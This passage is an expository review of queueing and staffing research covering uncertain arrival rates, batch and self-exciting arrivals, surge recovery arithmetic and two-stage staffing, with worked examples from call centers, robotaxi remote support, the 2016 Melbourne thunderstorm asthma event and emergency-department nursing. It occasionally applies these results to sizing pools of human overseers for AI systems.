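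| $250 | 1% | 1,233 | 186% |

Ignoring uncertainty in the request rate is nearly harmless if leaving a request unanswered is about as bad as losing 20 minutes of a person's time. It is very harmful if an unanswered request can lead to serious damage. For a pool of human overseers, the harm from an unanswered request depends on what a copy of the AI does while it waits, and is much harder to estimate than the value of a lost sale.

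The rule treats requests as a continuous flow and ignores the random timing of individual arrivals. To see how much this matters, Harrison and Zeevi simulated a center in which each day was equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the manager had to choose the number of agents before knowing which. Calls took one minute on average. On quiet days the arrival rate varied between 65 and 105 calls a minute, and on busy days between 90 and 140. An agent cost $240 for the eight-hour day, and each caller who hung up cost $2.

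A fully busy agent would answer 480 calls a day, preventing a loss of $960. The acceptable chance of overload was therefore 240/960, or 25%, for which the rule gives 115 agents. Harrison and Zeevi then simulated 1,000 days for every pool size from 90 to 140. The cheapest pool had 116 agents and an average daily cost of $31,060, while the flow calculation had given $31,100 for 115 agents.

With a constant rate of 100 calls a minute, the same average as before, the cheapest pool had 105 agents and cost $26,639 a day. Variable demand therefore required 11 more agents and raised the cost by 17%, even with the best number of agents. Part of the variation was a predictable rise and fall during the day, so a manager who could change the number of agents by the hour would have avoided some of the cost.

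The flow calculation was less accurate in Whitt's example, where it gave 120 people and the true optimum was 126. This is because the uncertain load in Whitt's example has a standard deviation of about 8, which is less than the roughly 10 that Poisson noise adds at a load of 110. In Harrison and Zeevi's example, the load has a standard deviation of about 20, twice the Poisson noise.

Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, turn this comparison into a general criterion based on the offered load, R, and the coefficient of variation of the arrival rate. If uncertainty about the rate dominates, the logic of the square-root rule fails, and the newsvendor calculation is "surprisingly accurate". By the random-rate formula, this uncertainty dominates once the coefficient of variation exceeds 1/√R. For a load of 1,000, the threshold is 3.2%, far below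 the forecast errors reported for real call centers.

The method also works for centers with several groups of agents. According to *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013), Harrison and Zeevi were probably the first to study such centers when the arrival rates of different kinds of call are jointly uncertain. A computer draws many possible combinations of rates. For each one, it finds the best way to assign the available agents and calculates the cost of the calls they can't answer. It then adjusts the group sizes to minimize wages plus the average cost of unanswered calls. Drawing the rates jointly accounts for the chance that two kinds of call surge on the same day.

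An exact answer is often unnecessary. Harrison and Zeevi found that total cost changes little over a fairly wide range of pool sizes near the best one, and the range widens as demand becomes more uncertain. They also expect a center that follows their method to be clearly overstaffed or clearly understaffed most of the time, because it can't adjust to demand as it appears. They based this view on conversations with people in the industry and acknowledged having no hard evidence for it.

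### How safety staffing should grow with the pool

The calculations so far apply to one load at a time. A planner whose operation is growing would also like a rule, comparable to the square-root rule, for how safety staffing should change. Under Taylor's law, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean to the power (1 + α)/2. Hong and colleagues therefore propose a power rule:

N = R + β × R^((1 + α)/2)

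With α = 0 this is the square-root rule, and with α = 1 safety staffing is proportional to the load. β must reflect both how variable arrivals are and how much waiting the planner will accept, so it can't be compared between centers with different exponents.

The exponent makes a large difference to how fast safety staffing grows with load. The table starts from a pool with a load of 100 and a safety staffing of 20 people, and shows how much safety staffing it would need at larger loads.

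| Taylor exponent | Safety staffing at a load of 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.21 (New York 311) | 20 | 81 | 324 |
| 0.63 (American bank) | 20 | 131 | 853 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Hong and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which the arrival rate varies randomly but tends to return to its average. This makes counts in neighboring periods strongly correlated, and the correlation fades as the periods get further apart. They show that this correlation affects only the factor β, while the Taylor exponent determines how safety staffing grows. They also adjust β because real pools have a limited number of people.

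Hong and colleagues tested their rule on simulated and real arrival data and found that it came closer to its service targets than the alternatives. They varied the length of the staffing periods and the distribution of handling times, and included arrivals that did not follow their model. One competing rule used the same power of the load but assumed that the arrival rate stays fixed once it is drawn. It performed significantly worse, which they attribute to its unrealistic assumption that the morning is as closely related to the evening as to midday.

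These results support the rule for setting staff at a center with plenty of data. They give less support to extrapolation, because the estimated exponent depends on the length of the counting period and the range of volumes. In the table, the staffing levels for exponents of 0.63 and 1 differ by 69 people at ten times the load and by more than 1,100 at a hundred times the load.

### When the square-root rule survives

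Maman describes the same range of possibilities with a random arrival rate of the form

rate = λ + λ^q × X

where λ is the expected rate and X is a random quantity with mean zero. The exponent q shows how fast the uncertainty grows with the size of the operation, and for large pools it corresponds to (1 + α)/2. There are three regimes:

- If q is at most 1/2, the uncertainty grows no faster than Poisson noise, and safety staffing proportional to √R is enough.
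- If q is between 1/2 and 1, safety staffing has to grow like R^q.
- If q is 1, the uncertainty is a fixed percentage of the load, and safety staffing has to grow in proportion to the load.

For the middle regime, Maman proved that if the pool has R + β × R^q people, then as it grows, the probability that a request waits approaches the probability that X is greater than β. With a standard normal X and β = 1, that is 16%. In a very large pool, random timing hardly matters, and whether a request waits depends almost entirely on whether the rate turned out higher than the staff can handle.

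In this regime, overloads do less harm in larger pools, because the share of callers who hang up is proportional to 1/N^(1 − q). With q = 0.8, a tenfold increase in the pool reduces that share by about 37%, although the same proportion of callers have to wait. With q = 1, the share who hang up doesn't fall, because the typical overload remains the same percentage of capacity.

Maman advises planners to plot standard deviation against mean on logarithmic scales, take q from the slope, and use the formulas for the matching regime. The slope was 0.875 for the Israeli bank's half-hour counts on Tuesdays and Wednesdays after 10:30. The fitted line implies a standard deviation of about 179 for a half-hour with 1,000 calls. If those calls took three minutes each, the offered load would be 100, and one standard deviation of safety staffing would be about 20 people, compared with 10 under the square-root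 rule.

Hourly counts at the Israeli emergency department had a slope of almost exactly 0.5, so Maman considers it reasonable to assume the square-root regime there. Such small counts may hide some uncertainty about the rate, but it hardly affects staffing at that size. At a load of 25 with a 10% uncertainty, the standard deviation is 5.6 instead of 5, so the square-root rule with factor 1 is less than one person short. This does not show that the same rule will work for a hospital network with forty times as many patients.

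The square-root form can also hold in large pools with strongly overdispersed arrivals. In *Staffing many-server queues with autoregressive inputs*, Sun and Liu (2020) model an arrival rate that rises and falls at random around a known average, as it might after a promotion or a power outage. They find that safety staffing should still be proportional to √R, but with a larger factor.

In one of Sun and Liu's simulations, the load was 500 and the target was for 30% of requests to wait. The usual square-root calculation gave 519 people, and 46% of requests waited. Sun and Liu's formula gave 527 people, and 32% waited. Safety staffing had to rise from 19 to 27, about 42%. When they made the fluctuations in the rate ten times weaker, both calculations gave 519 people, and the share of requests that waited was close to the target.

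Hong and colleagues explain why this result differs from theirs. Sun and Liu's model assumes that the rate's fluctuations grow only with the square root of its average, so larger operations have proportionally steadier rates. In the simulation just described, the rate had a standard deviation of about 32, or 6% of the average load of 500. With the same settings and an average load of 5,000, it would be 100, or 2%.

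Short fluctuations in the rate add less variance to the number of busy people than long ones of the same size, because they partly average out over the time each person spends on a request. In Sun and Liu's simulation, the rate returned to its average on about the same timescale as an average request took to handle, which halves the added variance. A forecast error that lasts all morning is not reduced in this way.

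Which rule is right depends on why the rate is uncertain. If it varies because many small groups of callers behave independently, their variations partly cancel out as the center grows, and a square-root rule with a larger factor is right. If one cause affects everyone, such as the weather or a letter to all customers, the uncertainty stays roughly the same percentage of the load. The exponents measured at call centers lie between these cases and are well above zero at both the American and the Israeli bank. This is evidence against relying on the square-root rule for a large center.

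### Why larger pools gain less than expected

Under the square-root rule, merging ten pools with a load of 100 each saves 68 people. With uncertain rates, the saving depends on whether the pools' forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

Suppose each pool's rate is uncertain by 10%. The standard deviation for one pool is √(100 + 10²), or about 14, so the ten separate pools need 1,141 people with a factor of 1. The merged pool still has a Poisson variance of 1,000, plus a variance from the uncertain rates that depends on how correlated their errors are.

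| Errors in the ten rates | Standard deviation of the merged pool | People needed | Saving from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45 | 1,045 | 96 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 81 | 1,081 | 60 |
| Identical | 105 | 1,105 | 36 |

If the pools' forecast errors are independent, merging reduces the number of people needed by more than under the square-root rule, because one pool can be unexpectedly busy while another is quiet. Most of that benefit disappears when the errors are identical, because all ten pools are then short of people at the same time.

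Further growth helps very little in that case, because the standard deviation can't fall below 10% of the load. A pool of overseers for copies of one AI model could be in this position even if the copies worked for thousands of customers, since a new version of the model might change how often every copy asks for help.

Reducing safety staffing in a large pool requires a smaller common error. The Canadian call center's forecasts had an uncertainty of very roughly 19% two weeks ahead and 13% one day ahead. For a load of 1,000 and a service target that must be met in 90% of periods, the two-step calculation gives about 1,279 people at 19% and 1,201 at 13%. A planner who could wait until the day before to schedule staff would need 78 fewer people for the same service.

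## What does a sudden surge do to a queue?

In a sudden surge, many requests arrive within moments of one another, so the queue reaches its full length almost at once, even if the day's total matches the forecast. On an unexpectedly busy day, by contrast, the queue grows steadily for hours. Most surges come from a common shock, a single event that makes requests from many sources more likely at the same time. For example, a blackout in San Francisco caused many robotaxis to request help from their remote staff at about the same time.

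### The arithmetic of one surge

Suppose each person in a pool of 100 takes five minutes to answer a request, so the pool can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally 18 requests arrive each minute, which keeps 90 people busy and leaves ten spare. Then 600 extra requests arrive at once. If the pool answers requests in order of arrival, the last of the 600 waits 600/20 = 30 minutes.

The backlog lasts much longer than that. Ordinary requests keep arriving at 18 a minute, so the queue shrinks by only two a minute and takes 300 minutes, or five hours, to clear. In general:

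longest wait = extra requests × handling time / people on duty

time to clear = extra requests × handling time / people to spare

With a normal load of 70, the pool has 30 people to spare and clears the backlog in 100 minutes, although the longest wait is still half an hour.

Most of the waiting falls on requests that were not part of the surge. At a load of 90, 5,400 ordinary requests arrive during the five hours and wait 15 minutes on average. All the waits add up to 1,500 hours, and the 600 extra requests account for only 150 of those. A surge twice as large would double both the longest wait and the time to clear the queue, so the total would quadruple. If the staff answered ordinary requests first, those would hardly wait, but the last of the 600 would wait five hours and the total would still be 1,500 hours.

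Extra staff shorten the recovery far more than they shorten the longest wait.

| People on duty (normal load 90) | Longest wait | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 110 | 27 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 140 | 21 minutes | 1 hour |
| 300 | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

To answer all 600 immediately, the pool would need 690 people, and 600 of them would usually be idle. The table leaves out random variation in ordinary arrivals and handling times. With Poisson arrivals and exponential handling times, the pool of 100 would typically recover in four to six hours, compared with the five shown.

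The square-root rule leaves large pools with proportionally few spare people, which makes them vulnerable to surges that grow with the customer base. A pool of 110 people with a load of 100 takes five hours to recover from 600 extra requests. A pool of 1,032 with a load of 1,000 takes about an hour and a half. But if an operation with ten times as many customers also has surges ten times as large, the larger pool takes almost 16 hours to recover from 6,000 extra requests.

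If the 600 requests arrive evenly over an hour instead of all at once, the pool of 100 still needs five hours from the start of the surge to clear them, and the longest wait falls only from 30 minutes to 24. The requests would have to be spread over the whole five hours to avoid a queue, because that is just slow enough for the ten spare people to keep up.

### Requests that arrive in batches

If surges are frequent, a planner can include them in the safety staffing. The simplest model is batch arrivals, in which several requests arrive at the same moment from one cause. Suppose that every batch contains n requests, that the batches themselves arrive independently at a known rate, and that handling times are exponential and independent of one another. With unlimited staff, the number of people busy then satisfies

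variance = mean × (n + 1)/2

A batch size of 1 gives the Poisson result. The factor comes from the average number of people working on the same batch as a randomly chosen busy person. The other n − 1 requests in that batch have had the same time to finish, and on average half of them are still in progress. Including the busy person, an average of 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 people are therefore working on the batch.

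Batches of 50 multiply the variance by 25.5. With an offered load of 100, the variance is 2,550 and the standard deviation is about 50, compared with 10 for Poisson arrivals. Scheduling one standard deviation above the mean therefore takes 150 people instead of 110. By the same calculation, an hour with sixty bursts of twenty requests, which has the same offered load, needs 132 people.

The distribution of handling times matters for batches, though it didn't for Poisson arrivals with unlimited staff. If one cause makes every request in a batch equally hard, the requests may all take the same time and finish together. The factor is then n instead of (n + 1)/2, and one standard deviation above the mean is 171 people for batches of 50.

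Batches and an uncertain average can produce the same variance at one load but have very different effects as the pool grows. The table shows the standard deviation of the number of busy people in four cases.

| Offered load | Poisson arrivals | Batches of 20 | Rate uncertain by 10% | Batches of one fifth of the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 14 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 102 | 105 | 317 |
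| 10,000 | 100 | 324 | 1,005 | 3,163 |

A growing pool still benefits from the square-root rule if batches stay the same size, although the factor is larger. It loses that benefit completely if batches grow with the operation.

### How many people do batches require?

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied batches of tasks in the remote support of driverless vehicles, under a scheme called look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle approaches a situation it may not be able to handle, a computer simulates many ways the next moments could go and sends each scenario to a remote operator, who chooses or draws a path. Several operators may get the same scenario as a check. One vehicle in difficulty can therefore create hundreds of tasks at once. A pool of human overseers might instead get one request from each of many copies of an AI system, but the mathematics is the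 same.

Their later version, *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (*Management Science*, 2025), extends the argument to other services, such as a car rental desk after a flight lands.

The main idea is to measure the queue in batches instead of single requests. With batches of 50, for example, 200 requests count as four batches. As batches get larger, each completed request changes the total less, and the total falls smoothly between arrivals. Only the timing and size of the batches remain random. The queue then behaves like a storage process, a model that mathematicians developed for reservoirs, where rain arrives in sudden amounts and water drains steadily.

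How fast the total number of requests falls depends on whether everyone is busy. A pool with c people for each request in a typical batch can handle c batches at once. With 150 people and batches of 50, c is 3. Above 150 requests, everyone is busy and the total falls at a constant 30 requests a minute, as in the arithmetic of a single surge. Below 150, some people are idle and the total decays exponentially, halving about every three and a half minutes.

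When batches are large, the probability that everyone is busy depends on how often batches arrive and on c, the ratio of staff to batch size, but not on batch size itself. If batches double in size, the pool also has to double to give the same service. Daw and colleagues therefore say that there is no economy of scale in batch size.

Solving their equations for batches of 50 and an offered load of 100, with five-minute handling times, gives these approximate results.

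| People on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait of those that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 84% | 12 minutes |
| 150 | 36% | 2 minutes |
| 170 | 22% | 90 seconds |

With single Poisson arrivals, 110 people would keep the share of arrivals that wait to 24% and the average wait to 30 seconds. With batch arrivals, even 150 people, the mean plus one standard deviation, are not enough to match that service. A batch can arrive when many people are free and still fill the pool, so its last members have to wait.

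Daw and colleagues warn against two shortcuts. The first is to treat the batches as a faster stream of single requests, which in this example leads to 110 people and very poor service. The second is to calculate the staff needed for one request per batch and multiply by the batch size. One request per batch is a load of 2, and under Erlang C that load needs four people to keep the share of requests that wait below 22%. Multiplying by fifty gives 200 people, about 30 too many, because the calculation treats the pool as fifty small teams that can't help one another.

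### Taxi fleets and cities

Daw and colleagues applied their method to a fleet of driverless taxis in New York. They assumed that each taxi drove 70,000 miles a year and needed help once every 5,205 miles, the rate that GM Cruise reported for its San Francisco tests in 2018. They also assumed that each task took one minute, and they required that all operators be busy at once no more than 0.1% of the time.

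With batches of around 500 tasks, a fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more than 1,000 operators. Putting a human driver in every taxi would take the same number of people, so this is a weak result for remote support. At these rates, the fleet would request help about twice an hour during the evening shift, and only about 16 operators would be busy on average. The rest would be there to absorb a batch of 500. With batches of 250, the pool needed exactly half as many operators.

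Larger fleets use operators more efficiently, because batches from different vehicles rarely coincide and can share the same operators. Daw and colleagues also calculated the staff needed if every vehicle in a metropolitan area were driverless, using Waymo's 2018 rate of one request per 11,154 miles. The table gives staffing as operators per task in a batch. The average load comes from their published utilization, and the last column from their normal approximation, which adds 3.09 standard deviations to the mean for a 0.1% target.

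| Metropolitan area | Average load, in batches | Published staffing | Staffing by normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 23.7 | 27.1 | 34.3 |
| Los Angeles | 18.1 | 21.5 | 27.5 |
| Minneapolis | 8.7 | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| Phoenix | 8.0 | 10.9 | 14.1 |

The published figures look too low for the stated target. In New York, the load has a standard deviation of about 3.4 batches, so 27.1 is only one standard deviation above the mean. Even with unlimited staff, the load would exceed that level about 16% of the time.

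The error doesn't affect the main comparison. Drivers in Los Angeles cover about twice as many miles as those in Minneapolis, but the pool needs only about 1.8 times as many operators by either calculation. With batches of 100 tasks, the higher figure for New York is 3,430 operators for more than nine million vehicles.

These savings depend on batches staying the same size as the fleet grows. Daw and colleagues also consider batches that become both larger and more frequent. If batch size grows like the load to the power ν, safety staffing has to grow like the load to the power (1 + ν)/2. This is the same power rule that Hong and colleagues derived from Taylor's law, with ν in place of the Taylor exponent. An exponent of 0.63, as at the American bank, could therefore come from either batches that grow with call volume or an uncertain rate, and a planner can't tell which from the exponent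 alone.

Even small batches of arrivals require noticeably more workers in a very large system. In a simulation with an arrival rate of 100,000, Daw and colleagues found that batches of ten required nearly 700 more workers than single arrivals to achieve the same performance. When all the traffic came in a few enormous batches, all the workers were busy at once more often than with single arrivals, even with nearly twice the staff.

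They conclude that if the number of tasks per incident grows with the number of vehicles, remote support will be proportionally no cheaper than a safety driver in each car. The same would be true of a pool of people overseeing AI systems if an event that affects one copy of a model tends to affect a fixed share of all copies.

These results also apply when the requests in a surge arrive over a short period. Daw and colleagues proved that as a burst gets shorter, it becomes equivalent to a batch of the same size, whether an outside event causes the requests or each request triggers others. A planner who sets staffing for several hours can treat a burst of a minute or two as instantaneous.

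### Requests that trigger further requests

A surge can build without an outside event when one customer's question prompts others to check their own accounts and call. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, in which each arrival raises the arrival rate by a fixed amount and the increase then fades.

Suppose each request triggers h further requests on average, and each of those triggers h more. One original request then leads to a total of

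1 + h + h² + … = 1/(1 − h)

requests, including itself. If h is 0.5, the total is 2, and if h is 0.9 it is 10. The index of dispersion over long periods is 1/(1 − h)², which is 4 for an h of 0.5 and 100 for an h of 0.9. It exceeds the average cluster size because clusters vary in size and the large ones contribute most of the variance. At an h of 1, the process no longer settles down to a steady average rate.

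*Perfect Sampling of Hawkes Processes and Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2020) measures the effect on waiting by simulating five queues, each with one server who was busy two-thirds of the time. The queues had the same average arrival rate and differed only in how many arrivals were triggered by earlier ones. The table converts the results to a five-minute handling time and adds the standard formula for Poisson arrivals.

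| Further requests triggered by each request | Average wait | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.3 | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 0.5 | 22 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 0.7 | 52 minutes | 89 minutes |

These are the waits that someone arriving at a random moment would face. Actual requests would wait longer on average, because most arrive in clusters, when the queue is already growing.

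A large pool would have much shorter waits than a single server, since many people can work on a cluster together. The infinite-server approximation requires the mean and variance of the number of people who would be busy if staff were unlimited, and *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes* (2017) derives both exactly. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023) cites a proof by Gao and Zhu that this number becomes approximately normal as the rate of original requests grows. If h stays the same as that rate grows, the variance grows in proportion to the load, as it does for batches of fixed size, and the square-root rule still holds with a larger factor.

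Exact solutions are hard to find when staff are limited, so the same study develops a numerical method that learns from data. A planner who relies on an estimate of h needs a precise one, because raising h from 0.8 to 0.9 quadruples the long-run variance.

### Rates that stay high for hours

The arrival rate can also rise unexpectedly and stay high for a few hours, which is longer than a single burst but shorter than a busy day. *Staffing for Many-Server Systems Facing Non-Standard Arrival Processes* (Heemskerk, Mandjes and Mathijsen, 2020) models this with a busyness factor that changes every hour. Each hour's factor is a weighted average of a new random value and the values from several previous hours, so busyness partly carries over. The paper then applies the infinite-server approximation, taking this carry-over into account.

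How much this matters depends on how long busy spells last compared with how long a request takes to handle. In one of their experiments, the load was 35 and requests took two hours on average. Each hour's factor was the average of six hourly values, which made the rate uncertain by about 13%. The table compares that case with others that have the same uncertainty in any single hour. The last column applies the same settings to a pool ten times larger.

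| How long busyness lasts | Variance added at a load of 35 | Standard deviation at a load of 35 | Standard deviation at a load of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0 | 5.9 | 19 |
| A new value every hour | 5 | 6.3 | 29 |
| Carries over for six hours | 14 | 7.0 | 42 |
| Lasts indefinitely | 20 | 7.4 | 49 |

The carry-over nearly triples the variance that the uncertain rate adds. This hardly changes the number of people needed at a load of 35, but at 350 a planner who looked at each hour separately would underestimate the standard deviation by almost a third. If requests took five minutes instead of two hours, the queue would behave almost as if the rate were permanent, even if the rate changed every hour.

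The rule worked fairly well in the simulated pool with a load of 35. Heemskerk and colleagues scheduled 45, 48 and 52 people for targets of 10%, 5% and 1% of requests having to wait. The actual shares were about 12%, 5.5% and 1.7%. The infinite-server approximation again underestimated how many requests would wait. Fewer requests waited when the people making them could give up.

Heemskerk and colleagues fitted their model to arrivals at an Israeli emergency department on 224 Sundays. Compared with a Poisson model, giving each hour its own random factor reduced the error in matching the variances and correlations of the arrivals by 20%, and letting busyness carry over from the previous ten hours reduced it by 66%. When they simulated staffing based on the carry-over model, the share of patients who waited was fairly steady for most of the day but reached about twice the target around noon.

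In the case Heemskerk and colleagues studied, arrivals rose steeply during the morning, and their rule raised staffing in step with the expected load. But the rule assumed that nobody was already waiting, so a small backlog early in the rise grew faster than the staff could clear it. They then moved some staff from hours when variability was falling to hours when it was rising. This removed most of the peak in waiting with almost the same number of staff hours, although the share of arrivals that waited still exceeded the target. They concluded that the steep daily pattern hurt the rule's performance more than random variation in arrivals or the persistence of that variation did.

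### The Melbourne asthma surge

On 21 November 2016, thunderstorms crossed Melbourne at the end of a hot working day and set off breathing problems in thousands of people. Forecasters had predicted the storms three days earlier. According to the Coroners Court of Victoria (2018), the authority that answers emergency calls had rostered extra police call-takers, who normally also take State Emergency Service calls. Nobody had foreseen a surge in ambulance calls.

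The surge began at about 6 pm. In less than an hour, the time to answer a call rose to more than four minutes, against a target of five seconds, according to SBS's *The invisible threat*. Between 9 pm and midnight, ambulance calls were still 147% above forecast, according to the Inspector-General for Emergency Management's *Review of response to the thunderstorm asthma event of 21–22 November 2016* (2017). They fell below forecast at about 7 am, for the first time in 13 hours.

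On 21 November, the Victorian Department of Health counted 1,626 (73%) more calls than forecast. The forecast was therefore about 2,230 calls, or an average of 93 an hour. If the forecast was roughly even over the day and nearly all of the extra calls came after 6 pm, the line received about 500 calls an hour from 6 pm to 9 pm, more than five times the forecast, and about 230 an hour from 9 pm to midnight.

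Ordinary safety staffing can't absorb a surge of that size. A planner who expected the rate to be uncertain by 20% and wanted enough people for 90% of days would schedule for a load about 26% above the forecast. New calls also kept arriving faster than forecast through the night. The recovery arithmetic is for a single batch that call-takers can start to clear straight away, so it would have been too optimistic even for a planner who knew how many calls had come in the first few minutes.

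Agencies also had little information at first about why people were ill or how many more would call, according to the final report by the Inspector-General for Emergency Management. Comparisons with earlier disasters would not have helped much, because call-takers answered almost four times as many calls as during the Black Saturday bushfires, according to The New Daily's *Thunderstorm asthma* (2017).

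The surge also spread to other services. A nurse-staffed telephone line received 313 calls about breathing and allergy problems, compared with an average of 63 about breathing problems on the previous four Mondays. Over two days, public emergency departments in Melbourne and nearby Geelong saw 9,909 people, 3,270 more than in the previous week. The Inspector-General for Emergency Management reports that the event may have contributed to nine deaths. More call-takers would have shortened the wait for an answer, but many callers would then have joined a longer queue for an ambulance.

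## Can staffing be corrected once demand is visible?

Planners have to schedule most of their staff weeks ahead, when forecasts are least accurate. According to *Optimal call center forecasting and staffing* (Ding and Koole, 2022), call centers usually forecast demand about four weeks ahead. On the day itself, managers improvise by moving people between tasks or changing shifts, and surprisingly often they meet the service target by the evening. Two-stage staffing builds these corrections into the plan. The planner sets a base level from the early forecast, then adds or releases people when better information arrives.

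### How the price of a correction changes the base level

In Ding and Koole's model, a person who is scheduled in advance and works costs c. Someone added late costs c + c_u. Someone scheduled but then sent home or given another task costs c_o. Ding and Koole say c_u and c_o are typically 10% or 20% of c.

The newsvendor rule applies again, with the price of a late correction in place of the harm from unmet demand. One more person scheduled in advance saves c_u if demand is high enough to need that person and wastes c_o if it isn't, so the best base level satisfies

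P(actual rate ≤ planned rate) = c_u / (c_o + c_u)

The planner then applies the usual queueing formula to the planned rate as if it were certain.

In Ding and Koole's main example, a center expects 100 calls a minute, with a standard deviation of 20. Each call takes four minutes, so the offered load is 400. The target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Scheduling a person in advance costs 10, adding one late costs 15, and sending one home costs 1. The table's top row gives their result, and the other rows apply the same rule to different prices.

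| Cost of releasing a person | Extra cost of adding one late | Chance that the base level is enough | Base level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 489 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 411 |
| 10 (release saves nothing) | 5 | 33% | 376 |
| 10 (release saves nothing) | 20 | 67% | 445 |
| 10 (release saves nothing) | 90 | 90% | 514 |

The best base staffing level can be well below the expected load if adding staff late is cheap and nobody can be sent home. It can also be far above the expected load.

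If the planner knew every rate in advance, average costs in the main example would be 4,107. Without that knowledge, they are 4,300 with a base of 411 people and 4,228 with the best base of 489, so choosing the base well saves less than 2%. Late corrections save far more, because without them a planner who wanted to meet the target in 95% of periods would need about 543 people, at a cost of 5,430.

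The base level matters more when corrections in one direction are expensive. Ding and Koole also simulated a smaller center with an expected load of 80, where the usual method gave 82 people. When releasing a person cost ten times the premium for a late addition, the best base was 63 and saved 5%. With the costs reversed, the best base was 104 and saved 3.5%.

The case with reversed prices is described as one in which the center can't add people, but the model still lets the center add them at twice the normal wage. If nobody is available at any price, requests go unanswered, and the planner has to weigh the cost of idle staff against that harm rather than against the higher wage. The model also assumes that the manager learns the true rate before the period starts and can correct staffing at once.

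### What the morning reveals about the afternoon

Early calls help to predict later ones because a busy morning tends to precede a busy afternoon. Gans, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Parametric Forecasting and Stochastic Programming Models for Call-Center Workforce Scheduling*, represent this with one random factor for the whole day and derive how to update it from the first few hours. If the calls are otherwise Poisson, their formula is approximately a weighted average of the original forecast and the observed volume:

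weight on the observed volume = nc² / (1 + nc²)

remaining uncertainty = c / √(1 + nc²)

Here c is the coefficient of variation of the day's rate, not a staffing cost, and n is the number of calls the original forecast predicted up to that point.

Suppose c is 10% and a center expected 400 calls by 10:00 but received 480, 20% more. The weight on the observed volume is 4/5, so the manager should expect the rest of the day to be about 16% busier than forecast. The uncertainty falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

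A busy day becomes apparent sooner in a pool with more volume. With a c of 10%, the observed volume gets half the weight once the cumulative forecast reaches 100 calls. That takes five minutes at 1,200 requests an hour but five hours at 20 an hour, so in a small pool a busy day may not be apparent until it is nearly over. In real centers, early volume also predicts later volume less well than the formula implies, because correlations between periods usually fade over the day.

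Ding and Koole note that managers sometimes set forecast accuracy targets that Poisson noise makes impossible to meet. When the true average is 100 calls, even a forecast of exactly 100 is off by 8% on average.

*A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning* reports that call centers rarely revise the forecast after making the schedule, although doing so would probably improve accuracy. Mehrotra, Ozlük and Saltzman (2010), in *Intelligent Procedures for Intra-Day Updating of Call Center Agent Schedules*, offer a procedure for doing this. After each period, it tests whether the calls so far are consistent with the original forecast. If they aren't, the manager revises the forecast and looks for schedule changes, taking into account what each agent's schedule allows and what each change costs.

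Gans, Shen and colleagues tested the value of updating with data from a European bank that received several thousand calls a day and a North American bank that received about 60,000. They compared three kinds of schedule:

- a schedule that stayed fixed
- the same schedule, corrected after an update during the day
- a schedule that allowed for the later correction from the start

Over 76 test days at the European bank, corrected schedules cost less per answered call than fixed ones (p < 0.001), with no clear increase in callers hanging up. Schedules that allowed for the correction from the start cost even less, but significantly more callers hung up under the most detailed version, which considered 100 possible arrival rates. Costs followed the same order at the North American bank.

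Correcting a schedule later did not make up for ignoring uncertainty when it was first built. At both banks, schedules built on a single forecast rate led to more hang-ups than those built on four possible rates, even when the single-rate schedules were later corrected and the four-rate schedules were not. Using 100 rates instead of four helped little, whether or not the schedules were later corrected.

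### Surge nurses in emergency departments

Hospitals often can't cancel a nurse's shift at the last minute, so they can correct staffing only upward. Hu, Chan and Dong, in *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, study departments that set a base level weeks ahead and can call in surge nurses at higher pay shortly before a shift. For large departments, they find that the best base level satisfies

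P(load > base level) = cost of a planned nurse / cost of a surge nurse

This is Ding and Koole's rule for when releasing a person saves no money. Hu, Chan and Dong assume that planned nurses earn $45 an hour, two thirds of the $67.50 that surge nurses earn. If the late forecast were perfect, the department would plan for less than the expected load and call in surge nurses for two shifts out of three. The rule counts only the nurses' pay, and Hu, Chan and Dong acknowledge that nurses may dislike working this way.

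A two-stage plan is worthwhile only if the late forecast removes enough uncertainty, and no forecast can remove Poisson noise. Hu, Chan and Dong use Maman's exponent q, which describes how fast uncertainty about the arrival rate grows with the load. The saving from surge staff grows as fast as that uncertainty when q is above 1/2, but is small even compared with ordinary safety staffing when q is below 1/2.

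In one set of simulations, the expected load was 100, the rate was uncertain by about 32%, and surge staff cost 1.5 times as much as planned staff. Deciding staffing only once put 150 people on every shift. The two-stage plan used 94 planned staff and an average of 19 surge staff. It reduced total costs, including the cost of patients' waiting, by 17% to 20%. In a version with exponential handling times, the average queue fell from 19 patients to 8, and its standard deviation across shifts fell from 49 to 5, so the plan mainly prevented the worst shifts.

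The advantage of staffing in two stages had almost disappeared when surge staff cost six times as much as planned staff. It also shrank when the late forecast was less accurate. Once the forecast's error was half as large as the original uncertainty, a two-stage plan that treated the forecast as exact cost more than a single decision. A two-stage plan that allowed for the error remained cheaper in every tested case.

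Hu, Chan and Dong then applied the method to a New York emergency department that treats more than 90,000 patients a year and sets nurses' schedules four to eight weeks ahead. They estimated q at 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.99. The early forecast used only the day of the week and whether the shift was day or night. The late forecast added data such as recent arrivals, the weather and Internet searches for "flu".

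The late forecast reduced the typical error from 15.9 to 14.0 patients per shift. Poisson noise alone would cause an error of about 11.6, so the late forecast removed nearly half of the squared error that better forecasting could have removed. However, Hu, Chan and Dong fitted and evaluated it on the same year of data, which makes it look more accurate than it would be in use.

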